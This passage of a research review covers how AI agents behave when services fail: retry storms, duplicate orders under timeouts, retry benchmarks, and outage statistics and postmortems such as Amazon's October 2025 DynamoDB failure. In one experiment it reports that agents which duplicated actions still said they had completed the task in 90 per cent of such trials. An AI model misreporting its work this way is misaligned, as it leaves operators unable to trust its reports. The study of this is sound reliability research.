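Well-built agents could put less strain on a failing service than people do. A provider can tell an agent exactly when to try again, and the developer can program the agent to wait until then, whereas the provider can't stop millions of people from reloading a page. Many of the agents' tasks can also wait until the evening. If agents postponed 60 per cent of their requests when the service in the running example reported an overload, fresh demand would fall from 700 to 280 requests a second. The retry storm would then subside even if each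 remaining request was tried three times.

A few widely used libraries control retry behavior for many agents, so a single update could improve or worsen millions of them. But each owner has a reason to make their own agent persistent, because an agent that waits while others keep trying may get its answer last. None of the 23 projects that Mehan and Saluja examined coordinated retries between services.

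To find out whether agents will worsen or ease outages, researchers would need to measure how many requests one task produces during a fault, counting every layer and parallel copy. They would also need to know how much spare capacity providers have at their busiest hour, how many customers switch providers automatically and to which ones, and how many agents obey an instruction to wait. Providers' own measurements may be inaccurate. In Zhang and Wang's traced runs with cancellation on, the server's standard counter missed between a third and a half of the text the server processed, because it recorded a request only once the answer had begun.

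Whether a retry storm can sustain itself depends most on the average number of attempts per request while a service is failing. For a service running at 70 per cent of capacity, a storm can sustain itself only if that average is above about 1.43.

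## Experiments on how agents behave when services fail

If the connection drops after a supplier accepts an order, the agent may see only an error and order again. A hospital that needed 40 bags of fluid would then get 80.

An idempotent action has the same effect whether an agent carries it out once or several times. Changing the delivery address to the hospital's back entrance is idempotent, but ordering 40 bags isn't. A supplier can make orders safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to an order and every retry. If a second order arrives with the same key, the supplier sends back the first confirmation and ships nothing more.

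### Duplicate actions

In the largest test of this danger, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models from five providers through 25,930 trials of tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, with twelve kinds of fault. The services were simulated so that a hidden record could show how many times each action took effect. The table gives the share of trials in which agents duplicated an action. It omits one model, which completed only 87 per cent of its trials.

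| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect but the service reported an internal error | 8% | 47% |
| The request timed out but took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the strongest models usually checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it. This check works if the action is already visible. If the first request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing, sends a second request, and both take effect.

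Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. An agent can't distinguish a lost request from a slow one. To guarantee that the task is completed when a request is lost, the agent must eventually send a replacement, and a slow enough original will arrive after that.

Waiting longer before checking reduces duplicates but slows the work considerably. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour avoided duplicates in 84 per cent of trials and took 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted keys, agents avoided duplicates in 92 per cent of trials and took about a minute. They attached keys in 98 per cent of trials without special instructions. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the first attempt had no key.

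The number of duplicate orders in an outage therefore depends heavily on the type of fault. Suppose 1,500 of a company's agents time out while placing orders. At the strongest models' rates, they would create about 8 duplicates if the original orders had already gone through, but about 840 if those orders were still in progress. An overloaded service that is still working through abandoned requests could easily produce the second situation. A service that refuses requests with a clear error is much safer, because clear errors, including those from a lasting outage, led to duplicates in only 0.4 per cent of trials.

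Staff could not rely on the agents' own reports to find the duplicates, because in 90 per cent of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Every task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li retested six models without that instruction, their rate of duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

OpenAI's models show signs of improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated 65 per cent of delayed requests, GPT-6 Sol 46 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 25 per cent. Agents could also avoid duplicates by asking a human operator for help. When a service offered no way to check whether a request had gone through, the strongest models asked in 87 per cent of trials, and they duplicated requests less often than when they could check for themselves. But the simulated operator always knew the answer and replied within 15 minutes. In a real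 outage, thousands of agents might ask the same few people at once.

### Checking before retrying

A smaller experiment from August 2026 put the check into the software around the model. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) ran one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They simulated timeouts after an action, updates that took time to appear, partly completed actions, and conflicts with changes made by other programs.

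At the highest fault level, the check cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent for the account task and from 76 to 20 per cent for the invoice task. But the comparison agents had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the gain would be smaller for a model that already checks. When Li added a similar check to four newer models, the share of trials in which they did everything exactly once changed by at most three percentage points.

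Mansoor and colleagues also ran each combination only 25 times, and the drop in duplicates was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in two of six comparisons. In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried completed more tasks (80 per cent against 72 per cent) and produced fewer duplicates than agents that checked and then retried where necessary. The difference may be due to chance, but a retry does create another opportunity for something to go wrong.

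Preventing duplicate orders doesn't establish whether the original order went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately crashed agent software around the time it acted. Three simple versions each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. Another version repeated none. It recorded each action in advance, used idempotency keys and checked with the receiving system after a crash. Without that check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed an action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

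The hospital therefore doesn't buy the fluid twice, but someone may still have to call the supplier to find out whether the order exists. So keys alone don't remove the backlog of open orders that can keep a hospital waiting after its provider recovers. With the full set of safeguards, the software could also handle only about a seventh as many actions per second. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses on one machine at a time, so the experiment tested the safeguards but not the models' choices.

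### When a retry is justified

An agent can retry recklessly and be lucky, so counting duplicates doesn't fully measure its judgement. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test from October 2026, therefore score the decision separately from the result. They count a retry as justified in two situations:

- The service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key will have no further effect.
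- The evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without taking effect and can't take effect later.

The four synthetic tasks come from software development: starting an automated test run, reporting a problem, publishing a release and posting a review comment. In each, a request times out and a lookup finds nothing. The first attempt may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. Retrying without a valid key creates a duplicate in two of the three cases. The models made 1,728 decisions in total.

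In the first 960 decisions, the instructions explained the risk and supplied a valid key. Most versions also displayed a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in 40 out of 40 decisions however the instructions described the other one. GPT-5.6 Luna's results depended on the description:

| Description of the useless key | Luna used the valid key | Luna used the useless key | Luna left the task unresolved |
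|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

Other wordings gave a similar pattern. The label "recovery key" is misleading, so using it changes more than the style of the message. The result is still worrying, because one badly worded message from a popular service could mislead every agent that runs on the same model.

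The other 768 decisions tested whether the order of the options mattered. Terra and GPT-5.4 had no key and little information about the lookup. They chose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the task unresolved, which were listed in all 24 possible orders. Terra retried in 80 per cent of decisions when retrying was listed first and 98 per cent when it was listed later. GPT-5.4 retried in 57 and 82 per cent, respectively. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks.

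None of these retries met the definition of a justified retry. Liu and colleagues don't treat them as mistakes, because the instructions hadn't explained the danger. But Terra's contrasting results suggest that a perfect score with a key is weak evidence of what a model will do without one. This fits Li's finding that offering keys makes a large difference.

Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to four tasks and the wordings they chose, and note that OpenAI could have changed the models behind the model names they used. They also ran the models with reasoning switched off. Each trial had only one decision, and waiting never brought new information.

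That last restriction may matter a lot. In another test, Sol left the task unresolved in all 128 decisions. Li let a model of the same name take up to 40 steps, and it duplicated 65 per cent of delayed requests. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that doesn't retry at one step can still do so a few steps later. Single decisions are therefore a poor guide to how many requests agents would send in an outage.

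### What a failed attempt does to the next one

Failed attempts left in an agent's context lengthen its later requests, and *Why Retrying Fails*, a mathematical paper from May 2026, argues that they also make later attempts much less likely to succeed. Its main evidence is one pair of published scores for a coding agent, which solved 76.1 per cent of a set of software problems at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three attempts.

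If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6 per cent. The paper instead gives the second and third attempts a lower chance of success, p, and chooses p to match the published result:

0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 0.812

This gives p = 0.113, so later attempts would succeed only 11 per cent of the time. The result matches the score almost exactly, but this is weak support for the formula because p was fitted to that score.

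A simpler explanation is also possible: problems that defeat an agent once tend to be hard. The paper's other data suggests that this effect is large. A different agent, which started afresh each time, solved 33.2 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 49.5 per cent within five. If each attempt had an independent 33.2 per cent chance of success, five attempts would have solved 86.7 per cent. Old failures in the text can't explain that gap, because this agent didn't see them. They may still do harm, but these scores don't show how much.

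*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested the effect directly in small models. Given four possible next calls, the probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it was in the record. *Why Retrying Fails* recommends clearing the failed attempt before trying again, but in the small models this led to the most repetition, according to a summary in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). Describing the failure in a separate note worked better.

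Repeating a failed call is sometimes right, such as after a brief network fault. Woo and colleagues tested 13 larger open models and found that many retried too rarely. After a temporary error, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases. Removing the failed call from the record made Llama models much worse at stopping when a retry couldn't help. Keeping the failed call and adding a message with advice avoided that problem, although no single arrangement was best for every model.

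Agent software can change how often a model retries even when the model stays the same. An update to a popular agent framework that moves error messages to a different place could change the average number of attempts per request for very many agents at once, and therefore the risk of a retry storm.

### A hundred agents and a small backup

Tests of many agents at once have been very small. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), the catalogue of failures mentioned earlier, has only five entries. Pandey and Singh searched public bug reports for three gateways and kept only specific reports with a traceable source and a known cause. This left three entries, all about the same gateway, LiteLLM. The other two entries come from stress tests they ran for *ContinuityBench*. The catalogue is therefore useful for understanding how certain failures work, but not for estimating how common they are.

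Pandey and Singh reproduced the retry storm at a backup provider described earlier, using a script with 100 simulated agents and the same limit of 15 requests a minute. They compared fixed waits between retries with longer, random ones. A hundred agents are enough to show that fixed waits make agents return in waves and random waits spread them out, since neither effect depends on having millions of agents.

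A simulation of this size can't show whether a large provider would be overwhelmed, which depends on how many agents switch and how much spare capacity the backup has. About 6.7 million agents would have to switch at once to create the same ratio at a provider that accepts a million requests a minute. The script also gives every agent the same rule, but real agents use different software and may wait for different lengths of time.

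Small tests can miss faults too. An early version of Pandey and Singh's software kept track of almost every conversation when there were five at a time. With 100 at a time, it preserved the right history in only about 28 per cent of cases because it mixed up messages from different conversations, yet every request still returned a success code. A test with 100 agents could likewise miss a fault that appears only with 100,000.

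Even smaller numbers of real agents can interfere with one another. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 coding agents that shared one Anthropic account and one network connection. Three stopped running when their connections failed, and each lost about 45,000 tokens of work. Agyemang and colleagues think all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

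They then tested mock agents on a mock service. Five agents caused no trouble, but in runs with ten or more, between 72 and 100 per cent of the agents failed. Software that queued and retried their requests cut the failure rate to between 0 and 18 per cent. The mock agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the test probably overstates how fragile well-built agents are.

Automatic retries were the most useful part of that software, but in Li's experiment they cut the share of trials in which agents did everything exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent. The results are compatible because Agyemang and colleagues repeated requests to a model, which mostly adds time and expense, while Li's software repeated charges, emails and other actions. Agent software can usually retry model requests freely, but it should be much more careful about repeating actions such as orders.

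### Erring alike and being cut off together

Agents can also fail together by making the same mistake while every service works. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Ross, So and colleagues, tested this in September 2026 with simulated share trading. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios, each with a share price, an estimate of the share's true value and other information. They removed the part of each model's trading that followed the gap between price and value, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

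They also simulated a whole market of AI traders and traders that acted at random, testing three models one at a time. With accurate information, adding AI traders kept the price closer to the share's true value. Then, in every round, all the agents received eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Many sold when they should have bought. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

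Ross and colleagues conclude that using more models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of such failures, because capable models resemble one another regardless of who makes them. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The market simulations never mixed models from different providers, so they didn't test that remedy. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and if those are seven of the eight that the paper lists, only three pairs share a provider, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of sharing one.

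The paper's own figures suggest that using a variety of models helps. The variance in one model's unexplained trading was 0.021, and averaging over more and more models would reduce it by about half, to about 0.010, but no further. According to an appendix, mixing models can cancel errors specific to one family of models but not errors caused by information that all the models share.

The market experiment's result concerns agents making similar mistakes rather than losing service at the same time. A second provider may not stop purchasing agents from all ordering the same substitute fluid, but it can keep them working when the first provider loses power, even if the two providers' models reason alike. The result is therefore not a reason to go without a backup provider.

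The two problems could still combine if agents that reason alike all chose the same backup when their provider failed, and overloaded it. Li's experiment has another example of agents behaving alike. When the network delivered a request twice, eight of the nine models produced duplicates in 74 or 75 per cent of trials, although they came from five providers. No error appeared, so even the best model had no reason to act differently. Switching models would barely have helped, but letting agents attach keys to every request cut the duplicate rate to 7 per cent among the four models tested this way.

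### Large outages remain untested

None of these experiments tests a large population of agents during a cloud outage. Li's 25,930 trials ran separately, so one agent's retries could not slow down another's. The agents in the simulated market affected one another, but no service failed. Pandey and Singh's 100 agents all lost their provider at once, but they followed a fixed retry rule, as did the simulated callers that Zhang and Wang used to overload a real model server.

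A better test would give thousands of agents different models and software, let them share services with limited capacity, and then make one service fail. Researchers could count how many requests each task produces, how many agents switch to the same backup, and how many orders remain unresolved after the service recovers. They could also repeat the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents to see whether the results change with scale.

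## Statistics on outages and on how much people depend on AI services

Outage statistics cover full-scale failures, which no experiment with agents has reproduced. The most widely quoted figures come from Ookla, which measures internet performance. In June 2026 it reported 51 major disruption days at leading AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 in the same quarter of 2025.

### Ookla's disruption days

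Ookla's data comes from Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. The study covers 3.72 million American reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Of the 51 disruption days, Claude had 39, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. A date when two services were disrupted counts as two disruption days.

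A day counts as a major disruption if a service receives more than ten times its normal number of reports. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* explains that the normal number is the service's own daily median, and nocode.tech adds that Ookla took the median over all 471 days. This makes the count very sensitive to growth. Suppose a service receives 20 reports on an ordinary day in early 2025 and 300 a year later, because it has 15 times as many users, and its median over the whole period is 60. The threshold is then 600 reports. An outage in early 2025 that multiplies reports by 20 produces only 400 and doesn't count. A year later, just over twice the usual number of reports is enough to pass the threshold.

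Claude's record looks a lot like this example. It had almost no reports in early 2025, and in early 2026 its reports exceeded ten times their "normal" level on 39 of 90 days, too often for that level to be normal in the everyday sense. The threshold has the opposite effect on a service that was already large, or that has trouble so often that its median day is a bad one. ChatGPT had only two disruption days, but OpenAI listed 23 incidents on its status page in February 2026 alone, one of them major, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026).

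Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, concludes that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because firms that use an AI service take on its risks as well as those of the cloud it runs on. The reasoning is sound, but the disruption days don't test it, because a person who reports that Claude is down usually can't tell whether the fault lies in the model, the sign-in service or the cloud.

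### Published uptime

The providers' own uptime figures suggest that Claude did become less reliable, so growth in users can't explain all of the increase Ookla reported. The table compares the latest figures with older ones calculated from the outage minutes that Chu and colleagues collected. The older figures use the discount for partial outages described earlier.

| Service | Uptime, 2023 to August 2024 | Uptime, 90 days to August or September 2026 | Hours down in those 90 days |
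|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% | 8 |
| Claude's website | 99.84% | 99.4% | 13 |
| Anthropic's API | 99.92% | 99.46% | 12 |

The recent figures for the two websites come from Notebookcheck, and the one for the API comes from Anthropic's status page. ChatGPT's uptime has hardly changed, while uptime for Anthropic's services has fallen. The API's uptime was even lower in the spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put it at about 99.05 per cent for the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic may now discount partial outages differently, but that wouldn't explain the decline, because the API's older figure is still 99.72 per cent when partial outages are counted in full.

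Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, calls 99.05 per cent uptime substandard by the usual expectations of large firms. That figure is hard to compare directly with the large clouds, because they mainly publish incident reports, from which an uptime percentage can't be calculated. For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), Chu, Ilager and colleagues gathered 2,186 such reports from Google for 2016 to 2021, 774 from Amazon for 2016 to 2022, and 127 from Microsoft for 2019 to 2024. The companies differ in what they consider worth reporting, so these totals surely don't mean that Google's cloud failed 17 times as often as Microsoft's.

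*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) combines status pages, engineers' accounts and outage trackers into a larger registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic had 727 incidents and OpenAI had 650, while the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and two widely used libraries of software packages had 147 combined. This suggests that AI services fail more often than clouds do, but the registry has the same problem, because a cloud may leave out a fault that an AI company would post.

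Each extra layer adds downtime, so a model provider can be more reliable than any one cloud only if it spreads its work over several clouds and switches between them quickly.

### Why the records disagree

Status pages and user reports can give different durations for the same outage. Chu and colleagues compared OpenAI's record of a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024 with user reports on Downdetector. The reports began to rise at about 17:30, but OpenAI dated the incident from 17:56, when its engineers started investigating. They took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, 10 minutes to put a fix in place and another 7 to confirm that it worked. The official duration was therefore three hours, about 26 minutes less than the user reports suggest.

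Some failures never appear on a provider's status page. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, by Tauschek, reports that on 3 September 2026, when several AI services had trouble, outside monitors detected failures in Google's Gemini API, but Google posted no incident. A study based only on status pages would record Gemini as working that day.

Status pages can also make a service look much worse than it was. Anthropic's API was down for about 20 hours in the 90 days to late April 2026, a period that includes almost all of February. Yet IsDown, which sells outage monitoring, counted 55 incidents at Anthropic in February alone, with a combined length of 282 hours, equal to 42 per cent of the month. Incidents can overlap, and many of these involved raised error rates in one or a few models. An incident also stays open while engineers check that a repair has worked.

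OpenAI notes on its status page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. If a hospital's agent relies on one model and that model fails for ten hours, the hospital loses the agent for ten hours, even if the published average barely changes.

Companies' internal records are far more complete than any of these sources. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI in Microsoft's records for June 2020 to February 2024, while Microsoft published 127 reports about its entire cloud over a slightly longer period. Most of the internal incidents were minor, and customers probably never noticed many of them. Internal records also contain errors. In the same data, 11 per cent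 of the alarms that monitoring software raised about AI services were false, and people had to report 38 per cent of incidents because monitors missed them.

### Causes and repair times

Chen and colleagues also examined the causes of the most severe AI incidents. Faulty hardware, networks and storage caused 27 per cent, wrong settings 25 per cent, bugs in the code 22 per cent, customers' misuse 14 per cent and operators' mistakes 13 per cent. In about one incident in seven, the service kept answering but gave bad answers or had a malfunctioning content filter. This resembles the "silent degradation" described earlier, which uptime figures don't capture.

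Microsoft's engineers took 72 per cent longer on average to deal with incidents in AI services than with those in other cloud services. The published times are 1.12 and 0.65 "time units", because company policy kept the real ones secret. This is the best available comparison between AI services and other cloud services, because Microsoft recorded both in the same system. But 46 per cent of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the data ends in early 2024, so the gap may have narrowed.

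In a second, more recent Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. About 60 per cent started in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers. Infrastructure caused 20 per cent, wrongly configured models 16 per cent and operational failures, such as badly set alerts, 4 per cent.

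A quarter of the incidents lasted more than about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May. Fixing 28 per cent of cases required new code or settings, which took time to test. Engineers sent traffic elsewhere in only 4 per cent of cases, although Ranganathan and colleagues consider this one of the fastest remedies. In almost half of cases, engineers only monitored the problem until it went away.

In 96 per cent of cases, the fault affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses to which customers send requests, so these long repairs don't mean that all of Microsoft's AI customers lost service for two days. This suggests that most faults stay contained. But the study covers only levels 2 and 2.5 on a severity scale where 0 is the most critical, so it probably left out the widest outages, if there were any in those three months.

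Outside Microsoft, the causes of outages are mostly unknown. Wu found that 95 per cent of AI companies' status reports give no cause. Among longer outages with a stated cause, 27 per cent came from a cloud or other supplier, 20 per cent from a change to software or settings, and 19 per cent from too much demand. If only one in 20 of Wu's 709 longer outages had a stated cause, these percentages are based on about 35 cases. Companies may also be more willing to name a cause when someone else is at fault.

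OpenAI's services tend to fail less often than Anthropic's but take longer to recover. Chu and colleagues found this pattern for ChatGPT and Claude in records up to August 2024, and Wu's later data shows it too. In Wu's data, Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average length of 2.8 hours. OpenAI had 175, with an average of 5.1 hours. Short, frequent failures interrupt more tasks, while long ones are more likely to outlast the time an agent will wait.

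### Outages as natural experiments

Unexpected outages let researchers see what people do when an AI service stops working. Investors don't choose when ChatGPT fails, so a sudden change in trading during an outage is better evidence that they depend on it than a survey would be.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages that occurred during American trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent relative to its average. It fell further for companies that had released news that day, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news. The researchers also checked press reports for other services that had failed at the same times.

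A 10 per cent fall in trading is surprisingly large for a chatbot that was less than a year old. With only eight outages, one or two unusual afternoons could have changed the average considerably, and the data doesn't show who was using ChatGPT or how. But the timing supports the explanation. Trading didn't fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that people finished what they were doing and then had less new analysis to act on. An agent that consults a model before every trade would stop at once. If agents take over more of this work, the delay should shrink, which researchers could check in later outages.

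Studies differ on which investors depend most on ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more among institutions than among private investors during outages. Research described in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) found that private investors' trades had begun to follow the signals that AI tools draw from company information, and stopped following them during ChatGPT outages. These findings are compatible because the first study measures how much people trade and the second measures whether they buy or sell. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 to study whether ChatGPT leads private investors to trade alike, and argues that it creates a new risk for the whole market. That risk exists while ChatGPT is working, and an outage would briefly remove it.

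Wu's study comes closest to measuring programmers' output. It follows about 9,000 accounts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, whose owners write programs that trade automatically. The blockchain records when an owner releases a new program and when existing programs trade. The table shows the estimated effect of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic. A value of 1 means no change.

| Outcome | Ratio to normal | 95% interval |
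|---|---|---|
| Accounts releasing a trading program, same day | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Accounts releasing any lasting program, same day | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.05 |

Releases of trading programs fell by a third on the day of the outage and may have rebounded on the third day, so programmers seem to have postponed much of the work. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent lower, with an interval from almost no change to a 31 per cent drop. More than nine-tenths of the lasting programs these accounts released had nothing to do with trading, and releases of those programs barely changed, so a general slowdown on the blockchain is an unlikely explanation.

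The result is less consistent across other measures. In an hour-by-hour analysis, releases fell by 32 per cent during OpenAI's outages but did not clearly change when Wu combined outages at all 17 AI companies. Wu also couldn't see which tools programmers used or whether they switched. Still, programmers who could choose among several assistants apparently slowed down when one failed, which suggests that many had no substitute ready or didn't bother to switch.

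Programs that were already running mostly kept working. During outages at any of the 17 companies, the number of Ethereum trades that exploit price differences was 0.99 times normal. On Base, a related blockchain, such trades fell by about 5 per cent during OpenAI's outages. However, liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, fell to about a quarter of their usual level in Wu's main sample. Liquidations depend heavily on price swings, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outage began, so Wu does not settle on a cause.

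The programs that kept trading are not very reassuring, because they run without AI. They have to act within seconds or less, too fast to consult a large model, so their owners use AI only to write them. The hospital's purchasing agent would stop because it needs its model at every step, but a fixed program that reorders fluid whenever stocks fall below 40 bags would keep going. Firms could depend less on AI services by having agents write such programs for routine work.

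People can also keep some of what they gain from AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster when it was down. This partly addresses the worry that firms will lose the skills they need in an outage, but it applies only to staff who work alongside the AI, not to a hospital that has replaced its purchasing staff with an agent.

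### Rivals failing together and the part agents play

In Wu's registry, Anthropic's longer disruptions add up to 838 hours and OpenAI's to 887, out of about 16,000 hours over 22 months. If the disruptions were independent, they would have overlapped for about 47 hours. Wu's paper, which is about trading, doesn't give the actual overlap, but the data is public, so other researchers could calculate it.

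The longer disruptions at all 17 AI companies add up to 2,587 hours and cover at least 2,215 separate hours, so overlaps account for at most about 370 hours. Chance alone would produce roughly 150. The overlaps also include times when a single company had two incidents open at once, which aren't evidence of different companies failing together. The totals therefore rule out that AI companies usually fail together. They are compatible with complete independence, but also with an occasional shared fault, such as a cloud outage that stops several companies for half a day. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) was right to call the events of 3 September unusual.

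Even rare overlaps could matter greatly to firms that rely on a second provider. The calculation also counts disruptions of any severity, although slightly raised error rates at two companies are much less of a problem than complete outages at both. A more useful statistic would be the share of one provider's complete outages during which a particular rival was also unavailable.

There is even less evidence on whether agents make outages worse. Timeouts and exhausted resources in the inference engine account for about 42 per cent of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. A retry storm could start under these conditions, but the study doesn't separate first requests from repeated ones, or agents' requests from people's. In Chen and colleagues' data, 20 per cent of severe incidents ended without any action by engineers, sometimes because software had waited and tried again.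 Nobody has counted the cases in which retries did harm.

A single customer can overload an AI service. Chen and colleagues describe incidents in which one user's requests consumed so many resources that engineers had to limit how fast that user could send them. They don't say whether these users were running agents. A provider could check its own logs for the number of requests per task, the measure suggested earlier. If that number rose during a fault and stayed high after the repair, retries would be a likely reason for any delay in recovery.

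## Reports on particular outages

Outage statistics seldom include causes, but Amazon and Microsoft have each published a detailed account of one very large failure, explaining how the fault spread and why service stayed down long after engineers began repairs. The morning in September 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed is much less well documented.

### Amazon, October 2025: an empty address record

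Late on 19 October 2025, software in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service, because the DNS record that should have listed the addresses of its machines was empty. The region is Amazon's most popular, according to InfoQ (2025), and many of Amazon's other services there rely on DynamoDB.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the empty record to two copies of one program that got in each other's way. A planning program regularly produces a new list of the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate group of data centres, put the latest list into effect. Amazon runs three so that updates continue if one fails. That night, the sequence was:

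1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer lists. A second copy applied the newest one and began deleting old lists.
3. The delayed copy reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new list with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it didn't repeat it.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted the old list, and every address for DynamoDB disappeared with it.

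The deletion also prevented every copy from applying further updates, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. Each copy could run without the others, but all three wrote to the same record. A single copy would have been easier to disable, but it couldn't have caused this fault.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
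| 2:25 am | They restore the record, but new virtual machines still won't start |
| 5:28 am | New machines begin to start, many of them soon without a working network connection |
| 10:36 am | Network connections for new machines return to normal |
| 1:50 pm | Amazon lifts its last limits on starting machines |
| 2:20 pm | The event ends |

Restoring the record took 2 hours and 37 minutes. The whole event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, so more than four-fifths of it came after the repair.

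Most of the delay began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to check the server's state every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases ran out. Virtual machines already running carried on, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out before they finished, and the program queued further attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is a metastable failure of the kind described earlier, and the repeated attempts came from Amazon's own software. Engineers had no established procedure for ending it, but after about three hours they did so by limiting new work and restarting the management program, which emptied its queues.

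The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new machines. Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests over many machines, began using new machines before the settings arrived. Automatic health checks failed, passed and failed again, so the load balancers kept removing working machines and putting them back. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered another automatic safeguard, which took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched that safeguard off, and the connection errors stopped.

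The original fault began before dawn on the American East Coast, when demand there was low, though it was already morning in Britain. Recovery took most of the American working day. Companies could keep the machines they already had running, but would have struggled to add more as their customers came to work.

Amazon names no customers in its account of the outage. The outage stopped the messaging service Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025), and it also affected ChatGPT, even though Amazon wasn't one of OpenAI's main suppliers at the time.

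The fault also affected regions outside Northern Virginia, where some customers couldn't sign in to Amazon's control panel. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a service for analysing data, couldn't use one common type of credential anywhere in the world, because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. Amazon's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system it relied on then returned invalid data about customers' accounts. Amazon had prepared only for that system not to respond, so the invalid data locked legitimate users out of the support site for almost three hours.

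InfoQ reports that the outage revived a debate among engineers about spreading systems over several regions or leaving the large clouds. Amazon's account partly supports using several regions. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with Northern Virginia. But a second region was less useful to anyone who had to sign in to the control panel before switching to that region.

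Amazon turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix it. It also promised three measures to deal with what happened after the original fault: limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove, testing the lease system's recovery at scale, and restricting incoming work based on queue length.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026

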